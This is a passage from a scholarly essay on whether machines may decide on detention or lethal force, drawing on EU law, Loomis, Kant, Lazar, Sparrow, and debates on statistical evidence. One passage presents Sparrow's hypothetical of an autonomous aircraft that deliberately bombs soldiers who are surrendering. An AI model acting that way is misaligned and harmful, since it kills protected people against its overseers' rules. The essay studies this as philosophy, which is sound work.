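A procedure can also seem fair without being fair. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, and others only afterwards, when their views could make no difference. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than students who never spoke. This can support the intrinsic view, since people evidently value being heard even when it changes nothing. It also means a city could make its detention machine seem fairer by adding a friendly interview that has no effect on the score, which would defraud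 the defendants.

To learn whether a procedure is fair, researchers have to look at what affects its decisions. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that an earlier experiment had given to 31 American federal judges. Both experiments varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. The model did better if the measure is how closely decisions follow the law. Someone who thinks a court should also respond to the defendant in front of it may prefer the judges, but would have to accept that a defendant might lose for being unsympathetic.

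### What the law requires

According to *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, political entities with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of a right to a human decision. It can be a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to choose a human decision-maker from the start, or to exclude machines from certain decisions. Only the last would prevent a machine from using force before a human had looked at the case.

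The best-known version of this right is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises, but where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had supplied a score to a bank, which then refused a woman a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An institution therefore can't escape Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends.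 In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data, so a plausible account written afterwards would not be enough.

The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations, but a separate EU directive for law enforcement similarly forbids decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have an adverse legal effect. Such decisions are allowed only if a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. The EU's AI Act goes further and, since February 2025, has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The detention machine might fall under that ban, depending on what data it uses.

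Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many that police and courts use, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those in courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military use, so it would not cover the gun.

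American law has no general equivalent. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. The company kept its method secret, so Loomis could not find out how the tool had weighed the facts about him. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores, with written warnings about their limits, but not to treat a score as "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender could live safely in the community. Huq reads the ruling as excluding fully automated bail decisions too. The ruling guarantees that a judge will decide, but it did not give Loomis the explanation that Vredenburgh thinks he needed to argue with the judge.

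## Who may authorise force and who answers for it

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had the right to send him to prison because of the office they held, not because of any talent for predicting crime. Suppose a retired judge correctly works out who has been stealing bicycles from her street and locks the thief in her cellar for thirty days, the same sentence a court would have passed. She has kidnapped him, even if she feeds him well and made fewer mistakes on the bench than the judge who now has her job.

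Most legal systems let anybody use some force to stop a crime in progress, so she would have been allowed to grab his arm while he was cutting the chain. If the runner is an attacker, any competent stranger would have been allowed to stop him, because nobody needs official authority to defend five people from a man who is about to kill them. Arguments about authority therefore apply more to the detention machine than to the gun at the gate. The commander needs authority to close a road or declare a curfew, and a foreign army may not have it.

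### Kant on private judgement

People who agree that the retired judge did wrong disagree about why. John Locke thought that without a government everyone would have a right to punish wrongdoers. Because people are biased in their own cases, they hand this right to a state that will use it more fairly. Alexander Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, explains that for Lockeans liberty exists independently of the state, which is only an instrument for protecting it. People can replace an instrument when they find a better one, so a Lockean has no objection in principle to a less biased machine.

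Immanuel Kant thought the problem would remain even if nobody were biased. In *The Doctrine of Right* (1797), he argued that people are free when they are not subject to anyone else's choice, and that force can be justified when it removes an obstacle to freedom. But somebody has to decide who owns the bicycle, who took it and what should happen next, and the retired judge has no more authority to decide than anyone else. If she may impose her opinion on the thief, he may impose his on her. Kant thought this would be true however good people were, because each would still do what seemed right to her and have no duty to defer to anyone else. His remedy was public institutions that make, apply and enforce law on behalf of everybody.

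Arthur Ripstein argues in *Force and Freedom* (2009) that officials, who are people like anyone else, can act for everybody because their office limits what they may do. When a police officer arrests a man within her powers and for a purpose the law sets, he is subject to the law rather than to her. If she arrests him because he owes her brother money, she is acting as a private person, even though she is in uniform.

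On this account, better predictions would not authorise the retired judge to use force, or a company to start detaining people on its own initiative. It is less clear that the account excludes a machine operating under law, since a machine has no brother to favour. Kant compared the three branches of government to the steps of a syllogism, with the law as the first premise and the verdict as the conclusion, and machines can carry out syllogisms well. But he also pointed out that no rule can settle every question about its own application, because applying it would take a further rule, and so on without end. If the law leaves a case open, like the toy car in the park, and the machine's training data settles it, nobody with authority has decided the matter. A Kantian should object to that, but has much less reason to object to a machine that applies a precise rule.

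### Acting in the public's name

Volokh's essay reviews two books on what might be wrong with privatising public services even when private firms get the same or better results. In one, the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that some goods are inherently public. Their main examples are criminal punishment and war, both of which use force. In their view, a firm cannot provide these goods even in principle, because punishment has to come from someone who acts in the citizens' name.

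As Volokh summarises it, officials act in the citizens' name only if their decisions defer to the citizens' perspective and the citizens are answerable for those decisions. In a separate chapter, *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) conclude that AI decisions cannot count as made in the public's name, and that this bears on whether replacing officials with AI is legitimate or desirable.

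A perfectly obedient machine can fail a test of deference, because deferring means putting one's own opinion aside. A prison officer defers when she thinks a sentence too harsh but carries it out anyway because the decision isn't hers to make. The machine has no opinion to put aside, so it conforms to the law without deferring to it.

However, the state already uses many devices that cannot defer to anyone, such as the automatic lock on a cell. The prisoner is still in public custody because an official put him there. Whether a detention is a public act therefore depends largely on how much of the decision the machine makes. If the council debates a cut-off for detention in public, enacts it and publishes the results, citizens can hardly deny that they are detaining 2,000 people, 1,400 of them needlessly. They may be more answerable for that than for the decisions of a judge few of them have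 heard of.

Volokh, who says he comes from a Lockean perspective, doubts that objections like Dorfman and Harel's are really about privatisation. He advises critics to imagine a clever advocate who fixes each fault they find by adding a term to the contract. If they object that private prisons escape public law, the advocate has the government require the firm to obey it. American courts have done something similar by holding that inmates of private prisons have the same constitutional rights as other inmates.

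Someone automating the decision could also add a published cut-off, an expiry date and an appeal. The only remaining objection would be that no person made this decision about this defendant. Dorfman and Harel must hold that this matters even when the council has authorised everything that led up to the decision. Engin and colleagues must hold the same, because they place coercive decisions in a core that humans may not delegate. The lack of a human decision plausibly matters where the council has left the machine something to decide, but it is not obvious why it should matter where the machine applies a precise rule.

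### Lazar's three tests

The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a less absolute standard in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). He judges power by what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. The paper is mainly about online platforms, but he means these tests to cover any power that settles and enforces a community's norms.

Weighing costs and benefits shows only whether power is used for a good purpose. Suppose that a police chief buys the detention machine out of his equipment budget, sets the cut-off himself and tells nobody. Offences fall from 600 to 400, so he has used his power for a good purpose. But nothing would stop him from using it badly next year, and the people he detains can't hold him to any rule. Publishing the cut-off and letting defendants challenge their scores would fix how he uses his power, but he would still decide alone how many needless detentions to accept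 for each offence prevented. Lazar thinks the right to decide such things must come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures. If the council enacted the same cut-off after a public debate, the machine would detain the same people, but the cut-off would have been chosen by a body with the authority to choose it.

Anyone who governs will sometimes wrongly interfere in somebody's life. Lazar argues that people who have authorised a government have a weaker complaint when it errs despite following proper procedures. The city can use this argument to give its 1,400 harmless detainees some answer, though a poor one for those who are too young to vote or aren't citizens. The army can't use it to answer the man with the tripod, because he gave no such authorisation.

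Lazar makes an exception for emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to achieve something important enough to override these objections. A government that can meet the objections without unreasonable sacrifice has no need to override them. The exception may therefore cover the commander for a single night, but not a city that has run its courts for a century.

Lazar also argues that authority matters even where there is no force. He imagines a virtual world whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible, so nobody there needs to be threatened or punished. People would still want to know who gave the designers the right to choose what to forbid. An army that replaced its gun with a thicker wall would stop shooting people, but it would still decide who may use the road.

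Having a right to govern is different from being accepted. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean the belief, among people subject to a power, that those who hold it do so rightfully. In that sense, a popular tyrant is legitimate even without a right to govern. Abiri also argues that good performance does not amount to authorisation, and this holds whether legitimacy means acceptance or a right to govern. Social media, for example, gave far more people a way to publish, but many of them still asked why a few firms should decide what others could see.

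### Freedom without a master

If better results don't give a machine the right to rule, it might be because they never give anyone that right. The philosopher David Estlund argues this way against rule by experts. He says experts may have undiscovered biases, so reasonable people can doubt that expert rule would be better for them. He also holds that it is wrong to subject people to a power on grounds they could reasonably reject.

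In a paper in Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a special issue of a Hungarian philosophy journal, Zsolt Kapelner applies this argument to machines and finds that it fails. He imagines algorithms that make all political decisions without human supervision. He stipulates that they make much better decisions than people do, do not together form an artificial person, and are not tools of the engineers who built them. He argues that Estlund's demand for justification arises because expert rule puts some people above others, which rule by these algorithms does not do. The algorithms may be biased, but democracies make bad decisions too, and bad decisions alone don't make a democracy illegitimate.

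Kapelner thinks people ruled by algorithms would lose freedom. Republican political philosophers hold that a slave is unfree even if his master never interferes with him, because he lives at his master's discretion. This seems to require a master with a will, which algorithms lack. Kapelner replies with the case of a scientist who puts a chip in a man's brain and then leaves for good. Whenever the man is about to make a career decision, the chip switches off his deliberation and picks an option at random. Nobody else's will has replaced his, but his own no longer counts, so he is less free. Citizens ruled by algorithms would be in the same position in politics. Kapelner concludes that they must not trade this freedom for growth or efficiency.

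One weakness of Kapelner's argument is that a single voter's will already counts for very little. If two million people vote, each has only a tiny chance of changing the result, so losing the vote is not much like losing control of one's career. Kapelner can reply that an equal share in a decision matters even if the share is small. A second objection is more awkward for him. He distinguishes algorithmic rule from natural obstacles, such as being unable to breathe in space, because people set up algorithmic rule and could change it with a major effort. But if they could change it, their will still counts for something.

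His argument also applies less to the detention machine than it seems to. As long as an elected council sets the cut-off and can repeal it, citizens still make the rules and the machine only applies them. A defendant doesn't decide his own bail under a human judge either. Kapelner warns that even partial automation can reduce democratic control, and that would happen if the council could no longer tell what the machine was doing or had dismissed everyone who could do the job without it.

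### Officials who can say no

In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, the law professor Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracies need friction from the officials who carry out government orders. Civil servants challenge their superiors, demand justifications and delay orders they think wrong. An automated system removes these people, whom a citizen could persuade, and lets the government act without resistance. Clerks who merely click "approve" would not restore the friction. Livermore wants institutions where disagreement really happens, and he wants to preserve "the human capacity to disobey".

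On the night of 9 November 1989, a crowd gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing of the Berlin Wall. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport control, had no permission to let them through, but he opened the gate anyway. Until 1984, East Germany also lined parts of its border with West Germany with guns that fired when somebody touched a wire. No officer decided whether to fire each shot, so a crowd could not have persuaded anyone to hold fire.

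Officials can also refuse good orders. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. Livermore's main example also shows officials misusing their discretion. Albania's government has announced that an AI system will choose its suppliers, because officials were using their discretion to enrich themselves. He accepts that automation may be defensible there, but notes that officials can also use contracts to bring new communities into politics, and that an algorithm may not be able to tell this from favouring a relative. Bureaucracies bind officials to rules to limit such abuses, and less discretion would also help a claimant whose caseworker dislikes her accent.

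The value of disobedience depends on who is giving the orders. Suppose a government gives 100 orders to use force, five of them unjust, and officials block 40 per cent of the unjust orders and 4 per cent of the just ones. They stop two unjust orders and about four just ones, which is worth it only if carrying out an unjust order is nearly twice as bad as failing to carry out a just one. If 50 of every 100 orders are unjust under a later government, the same officials stop 20 unjust orders and two just ones. Nobody buying a machine knows who will control it in twenty years, so keeping human officials gives some protection against a bad government, although they will obstruct some just orders every year under a good one.

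Engineers could program the machine to refuse certain attacks, as Arkin does with his list of protected places. That would guard against a rogue lieutenant, but not against a government that can order the engineers to rewrite the list. The government would need only a handful of people to rewrite it, whereas it would need thousands of soldiers to agree to shoot.

### Sparrow's missing defendant

When force goes wrong, people look for somebody to answer for it. Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that with autonomous weapons they might not find anyone. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. It had reasons for doing so, but not good ones. If a pilot had done this, he would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument can be set out as follows:

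1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths it is likely to cause.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon will sometimes kill wrongly by its own choice.
3. Its programmers cannot fairly answer for that choice, because they built it to learn and to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
4. Its commander cannot fairly answer for it, because an officer answers for his orders and not for a subordinate's decision to depart from them.
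5. The weapon cannot answer for it, because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.
6. Nobody else could fairly answer for it.

Therefore, an army may not use such a weapon. Building a machine that could suffer punishment would not help, because sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Simpson and Müller attack the fourth premise with Sparrow's own comparison. He says that autonomous weapons, like child soldiers, can make choices but can't fully answer for them. Simpson and Müller agree that nobody may be fully responsible when a child kills someone and his parents could not have foreseen it. But they think Joseph Kony and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom their Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. Handing a weapon to somebody who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent, and the child's partial competence doesn't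 excuse the adult. The same goes for a commander who sends out a machine that is nearly, but not quite, fit to choose its own targets.

This is a good answer when the machine is unreliable. But suppose the gun at the gate has passed 36,000 trials without a wrongful shot and is more reliable than any guard the army could post. Switching it on is then nothing like arming a child. If it shoots the man with the tripod, the commander may not have been negligent, and it is again unclear who is to blame.

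### How reliable a weapon has to be

Simpson and Müller accept that such deaths can occur with nobody to blame, but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. They compare the weapon to a bridge, which engineers build to withstand certain loads and weather. The required standard depends on both the cost of building the bridge stronger and the danger if it falls. If it collapses under a load it should have borne, the engineer, the inspector or the driver is at fault. If a flood that comes once in 300 years washes it away, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to make it survive that flood could have done more good elsewhere.

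They also separate responsibility from blame. A company may sell a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, if the drug is worth having overall. It is responsible for the hallucinations and may owe compensation, but it isn't blameworthy. For weapons, the question is how reliable they must be, and whether any standard short of perfection is fair to the civilians at risk.

Unlike people who choose to cross a bridge and benefit from it, civilians don't choose to have an enemy's robots nearby. The worry is that an army would protect its own soldiers by moving the danger onto other people. To see when this would be unfair, Simpson and Müller adapt an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face some risk of death.

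| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Reduction at a minority's expense | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The policy that makes a minority worse off saves more lives than the equal reduction, but it is objectionable because nobody can justify it to that minority. Nobody has the same complaint about the unequal reduction, since it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble the unequal reduction, because one side's soldiers face no risk and the other side's civilians face less risk than they would from human soldiers. They would require the weapons to be less dangerous to those civilians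 than an all-human army would be, and as safe as is technically feasible. They want governments to test and license such weapons rather than ban them, and they would blame governments that fail to do so.

Their test can give different results for different civilians. Suppose that human guards would wrongly shoot ten in every 100,000 people who pass the gate in a year, and the gun wrongly shoots five. Among shepherds, who carry long crooks, the gun wrongly shoots 40 in every 100,000. The villagers as a group are safer with the gun, but the shepherds are in the position of the minority in the table, and on Simpson and Müller's principles the army owes them a gun that recognises crooks.

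Simpson and Müller's baseline is also open to dispute. They compare the weapons with a human army doing the same job, which leaves out any extra wars that safer weapons encourage. They call this objection serious but do not resolve it.

### Fault, and responsibility taken in advance

Others try to fill Sparrow's gap by arguing that somebody is always at fault, because a commander who knew that the gun might kill harmless people was reckless, and one who didn't know was negligent. But taking a known risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified. Surgeons know that some of their patients will die, and that alone doesn't make it reckless to operate. As a weapon gets safer, it wrongly kills fewer people, but a larger proportion of those deaths will be nobody's fault.

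A commander could instead accept responsibility before he switches on the gun, perhaps by signing for it. Eggert considers a version of this in which people who use an autonomous system agree to answer for any harm it does, on the ground that they expect to benefit. She doubts whether they could have an enforceable duty to agree, and notes that the expected benefit may be the same reduction in harm that justified using the system.

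A commander who signs to accept responsibility in advance can take on some kinds of responsibility but not others. By tradition, a ship's captain answers for a grounding that happens while he is asleep. He must explain it, and he may lose his command even if he did nothing wrong. People can take on that kind of responsibility with a job, but they can't take on guilt that way. A court that jailed the commander for a shooting he had taken every care to prevent would be punishing a scapegoat. So advance acceptance can ensure that somebody explains, pays compensation and resigns, but it can't supply someone who can justly be punished, which is what Sparrow was looking for.

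That leaves Sparrow's first premise, which looks too strong if it requires somebody to punish. Human soldiers also kill people by honest mistake, and few people think an army must stop using soldiers for that reason. Even serious failures may not lead to a trial. After the American attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. Sparrow bases the premise on respect for the people an army kills. But an army can show respect by admitting what it did, finding out why and compensating the victims' families, whether or not anybody deserves prison.

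### How much harm is accountability worth?

Eggert calls the view behind Sparrow's premise the Accountability Condition, which holds that delegating harm to a machine is permissible only if accountability for the harm is possible. She thinks the condition has some merit, because a world in which people can put wrongs right is better than one in which they can't. She does not mean that an army may kill someone as long as it pays compensation afterwards. But she also points out that people can owe compensation without being culpable, because they caused the harm or benefited from it, or belong to a group that did. Delegating harm to a machine does leave a gap in punishment, because punishment requires a culprit.

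The harder case is when using humans would make accountability possible but also cause more harm, which Eggert calls the Reduction/Rectification Conflict. Suppose that human guards wrongly kill ten people a year, and that an inquiry finds a guard at fault in four of those cases. The gun wrongly kills eight, and nobody is at fault for any of them. Let *s* be the share of a death's badness that holding someone to account makes up for. The guards' harm is then equivalent to 10 − 4*s* deaths, against eight for the gun, so the guards are better only if *s* is more than one half. If the gun killed only two people, *s* would have to be more than two, meaning that holding a guard to account did more than twice as much good as the death did harm.

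Few bereaved families would say that a conviction makes up for half of what they lost. If it makes up for a twentieth, accountability in this example is worth one extra death every five years. Even that may be too much, since somebody would have to die so that others could see a guard convicted. Eggert suggests that it would be fetishistic to prefer more harm in order to have someone to blame, since wrongs matter in the first place because of the people whose rights they violate. She leaves the exact weight open and says it may vary from case to case.

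A lower death toll does not determine what the army owes each victim. Eggert notes that when machines replace people, some of those who die would otherwise have lived. A human guard might have recognised the tripod, and the man's family can't take much comfort from the two other lives the gun saved that year. Their claim to compensation is just as strong as if a guard had shot him.

Accountability can also prevent deaths, as well as provide redress for them. An army that never has to answer for its gun may stop testing it, and eight wrongful shootings a year could become twelve. Guards would then be the better choice based on the number of deaths alone. But the army can avoid this and keep the gun by naming an officer who must explain every shooting and switch the gun off if he can't.

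In the detention case, there may be less accountability to lose than people suppose. Since *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), Americans have not been able to sue state judges for damages over their judicial decisions under the main federal civil rights law, even when a judge acted maliciously. A judge who needlessly detains a man for four months pays him nothing, though she must sign the decision and a higher court may reverse it. The city could require nearly as much of the councillors who set the machine's cut-off, but they would be signing a number without having seen any of the people the machine detains.

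## Whether a probability can justify force against an individual

Suppose one of those councillors does meet a man the machine detained. He spent four months in jail, and he is one of the 1,400 who would have hurt nobody. When he asks why the city locked him up, she can truthfully tell him that 30 of every 100 people the machine detains would have committed a violent offence, and that the judges were right about only 20 in 100. He can accept both figures and still object that they are about other people.

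Lawyers and philosophers have discussed complaints like his for decades, mostly about trials. They disagree about what is wrong with using statistics against an individual, and some doubt that there is anything wrong with it.

### Ten tickets for a thousand spectators

In a well-known example, a thousand people watch an event at a stadium, but only ten of them bought tickets. John was there, and nobody knows anything else about him. The chance that he is a gatecrasher is 99 per cent, yet almost everyone thinks a court should not convict him. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) points out that people would be willing to convict him on a video recording that was no more reliable than this statistic.

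They make the same comparison with a bus that causes an accident. A court may find against the Blue Bus Company if a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time says the bus was the company's, but usually won't if the only evidence is that the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. The example comes from a real case in Winthrop, Massachusetts, where a bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked one in 1941. She sued the only company with a route on that street and lost, although a civil claimant has to show only that her claim is more likely true than false. The state's highest court held that "mathematical chances" were not enough.

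If the chance of a mistake is the same, it is hard to say what the witness provides that the market share doesn't. The three best-known answers have different implications for a learned risk score, which software calculates from patterns in past cases.

### Evidence with a causal link

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that people want evidence with a causal connection to the fact in dispute. In her example, a taxi causes an accident in a town where six out of ten taxis are red. If a witness says that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain what she saw. If the red taxi company's party for its drivers that evening became a drunken brawl, the party would explain the accident. If a drunk driver crashed a red taxi four blocks away soon afterwards, his drunkenness would explain both crashes. But the number of red taxis in town doesn't explain why a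 red one would have caused the accident, and the accident doesn't explain the number.

Statistical evidence can pass this test. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, that suggests that the employer intends to discriminate, which would explain both the figures and the refusal to hire a particular applicant.

Something recorded in a defendant's file might help to cause a future offence, or the two might have a common cause, but the offence can't have caused anything already in the file. Suppose two men each have a 30 per cent risk of violence. One has threatened his brother and bought a knife. The other is 19 and lives in a district where the police make many arrests. On Thomson's account, the evidence is individualised for the first man but probably not for the second. A learned score may treat them alike, since it can use any correlation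 that improves its predictions, causal or not.

A causal link doesn't make the evidence fair to use, however. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, lists financial stress, parental neglect, domestic violence and the criminality of friends or family among the things that can raise a risk score. Any of these might help cause crime. If neglect does, a man whose parents neglected him would face individualised evidence, but he would have at least as much reason to complain as the 19-year-old.

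### If the facts had been different

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher answer with a condition called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. If John had bought a ticket, a court relying on the statistics would still have convicted him, because nearly everybody else would still have been a gatecrasher. A court relying on a decent recording probably would not have. Sensitivity also explains why someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know that it has lost just because the odds are a million to one, but does know once she has checked the numbers in a newspaper, even if newspapers make mistakes just as rarely.

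They then deny that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. A court that ignores good statistical evidence makes more mistakes, and they think it would be a kind of fetishism to accept more wrongful convictions so that the correct ones count as knowledge. They return to this charge in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. They distrust statistical evidence because of its effect on incentives, an argument they adapt from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. If John expects the court to convict him because 98 per cent of the crowd are gatecrashers, the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy a ticket.

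A score based on a man's age and record is mostly insensitive, because it would have been the same whether or not he was going to offend. Its effect on incentives depends on what it counts. Enoch and colleagues note about character evidence that using a person's record against him weakens his incentive to behave once he has a record, but strengthens his incentive not to acquire one. A score that counts a man's own convictions gives him a reason to avoid the first, but he can do little about a score that counts his brother's.

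The philosopher Martin Smith objects in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that a court often can't tell whether its evidence is sensitive. He imagines a riot in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop that sold only one. The police stop Joe, who has one of the televisions. If Joe stole it on impulse, the evidence is sensitive, because he would have gone home without a television if he hadn't stolen it. If he is the one customer who paid, the evidence isn't sensitive. So the court would have to know whether Joe is guilty before it could apply the test.

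### Mistakes that need explaining

Smith instead asks whether we would need an explanation if the evidence turned out to be misleading. If the witness was wrong about the bus, there must be an explanation, such as that she lied or that another company's bus had a Blue Bus logo, but there is nothing to explain if the company owned most of the buses and another company's bus caused the accident. Smith says evidence gives a claim "normic support" when the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. He proposes that courts require both normic support and a high probability.

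This standard would block some convictions that courts now allow. Sometimes the police run DNA from a crime scene through a database and find a match with somebody they had no other reason to suspect. An innocent person could match by chance, however unlikely that is, so the match alone doesn't give normic support. Smith accepts that readers may reject his standard for this reason. Enoch and colleagues think their account can allow for DNA evidence, because if the suspect hadn't committed the crime, the police would probably not have found his DNA at the scene.

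The high-scoring man's harmlessness needs no explanation, since 70 in every 100 people with such a score are harmless. The same would be true if a more accurate machine found a group in which 95 per cent of people went on to offend, because a harmless member would be one of the other 5 per cent. So on Smith's account, a score based only on how often similar people offend can't establish that this man will offend, however good the data.

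However, the city doesn't have to claim that he will, which would be false for most of the people it detains and would fail even the civil standard of proof. It claims only that his risk is 30 per cent, and frequencies are good evidence of a risk. Smith accepts that one could justifiably believe that Joe very probably stole the television. Enoch and colleagues add that relying on statistical evidence for some precautions against harm doesn't seem suspicious even at first. The three accounts therefore don't show anything wrong with the score as an estimate, and the difficulty lies in treating a risk as grounds for locking somebody up.

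### Harm that nobody has done yet

A person becomes liable to harm through his own conduct. Suppose the city detains a man in January who would otherwise have stabbed a stranger in March. He is one of the 600 detainees who would have offended, but when the city detains him he has done nothing to the stranger and may not even have thought of it. If he has lost his right not to be detained, the stabbing can't be the reason. The prediction therefore doesn't make any of the 2,000 liable, even those it is correct about.

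Several philosophers of law base a similar conclusion on respect. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, cites Ronald Dworkin's view that it is unjust to detain a person on a prediction, however accurate, because this denies his claim to equal respect. She also quotes Antony Duff, who thinks everyone is entitled to a "presumption of harmlessness" until he loses it through his own criminal conduct. The police arrested each of the 10,000 people for a suspected offence, and those who are guilty may have lost some protection. But a risk score isn't evidence that a person is guilty, and a trial would be a better way to find out.

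Without liability, the city needs a lesser-evil justification, like the one for quarantine. A traveller with a dangerous infection has done nothing wrong, but the state may isolate him if the danger is great enough. The machine detains 2,000 people to prevent 600 offences, which is three and a third detentions per offence. If a lesser-evil justification requires the good to be at least twice the harm, an offence must be more than six and a half times as bad as a detention. That is plausible for a murder but not for a shove outside a pub. States also try to make quarantine comfortable because it isn't a punishment, whereas people detained before trial usually go to an ordinary jail.

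In *Salerno*, the US Supreme Court classed detention for dangerousness as regulation, not punishment. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that predictive punishment is incompatible with negative retributivism, the view that nobody may be punished without deserving it. A city that relied on *Salerno* could answer that its detainees are not being punished, but that answer would be less convincing if the city held them in prison-like conditions.

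The gate is different because the evidence concerns an attack already happening. If the runner is an attacker, he has made himself liable by running at the gate with a weapon, and the only uncertainty is whether he has done so. The evidence also does better on all three accounts. A rifle in his hands would cause the image on the camera. If he were carrying nothing, the software would probably not report a weapon. If it reported a weapon when he was carrying a tripod, the error would need an explanation.

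Evidence of the right kind can still be weak. If the gun's software flags about fifty harmless people for each attacker, the chance that a flagged man is an attacker is only about 2 per cent. Smith notes that evidence can give normic support to a claim that is still fairly improbable, which is one reason he would also keep a probability threshold. So although an attack would make the runner liable, the commander may not have enough evidence of one. The city's estimate may be accurate, but it is of something that wouldn't make anybody liable.

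### Judges generalise too

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that individual and statistical evidence differ much less than people think. We believe an eyewitness because people in her position have usually been right. A judge who distrusts a defendant because he won't meet her eye is generalising from other defendants, and she has probably never checked how many of them were guilty. Smith quotes the legal scholar Laurence Tribe as saying that "all factual evidence is ultimately 'statistical'".

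Courts can't avoid the problem by refusing to predict. Geddes observes in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that almost every decision in criminal justice already requires a prediction, such as whether a defendant will flee before trial or whether a prisoner is ready for parole. If it is wrong to detain a man because of what other people did, then the judges also wronged 2,000 people by using worse generalisations.

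This is a strong reply to the view that a judge sees the real person while a machine sees only a category. But two equally high estimates can differ in how easily new evidence would change them. Suppose one man's 30 per cent risk is based on five entries in a database, and another's on a month of investigation. If the first man turns out to have moved abroad to look after his mother, his estimated risk might fall to 2 per cent. The second man's estimate is less likely to change, because the investigators would already have found out something like that. Jorgensen calls the second kind of estimate resilient. She argues that it is reckless to harm somebody on an estimate that one new fact could overturn, and that the more serious the harm, the more resilient the estimate must be.

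Deliberation can therefore change the evidence only if it includes inquiry. A judge who asks the man where he is living now and has somebody check his answer learns something new. If she only thinks harder about the same five entries, she may weigh them better or worse, but she has no more evidence than the machine had. Engineers could also design the machine to request missing information before it recommends detention, so the need for a resilient estimate is a reason to investigate, but not necessarily to have a human decide.

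### Burdens a person can avoid

Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, warns that risk assessment tools are turning the subject of criminal law from an autonomous individual into a "predicted object". Jorgensen accepts that people have a right to be treated as individuals but denies that this right rules out statistics. She interprets it as a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. In her view, the state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and good average results are not enough. She also argues that one person's wrongdoing doesn't weaken another's claim against bearing extra burdens, even if both belong to the same group.

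She sets three conditions for using a fact about people as a predictor in criminal law:

- People must be able to control it, in practice as well as in principle, which excludes race, a poor education and living in a high-crime district.
- The state must be open about using it, so that people can avoid it or campaign against it.
- Any extra burden that people can't avoid must bring larger benefits to the same people.

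Officials sometimes say that publishing the predictors would let criminals game them. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only if people can easily change the predictor while remaining just as dangerous. Applicants who study for a law school's entrance test to game it also become better at the reasoning they will need there. She thinks that if a predictor is so loosely connected with crime that people can game it, the state has little justification for using it secretly to impose such heavy burdens.

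The detention machine would probably fail the third condition. If the city has 500,000 residents, preventing 600 offences reduces each resident's risk of being a victim by about 12 in 10,000. The harmless detainees share in this benefit, but it is tiny compared with the harm of four months in jail.

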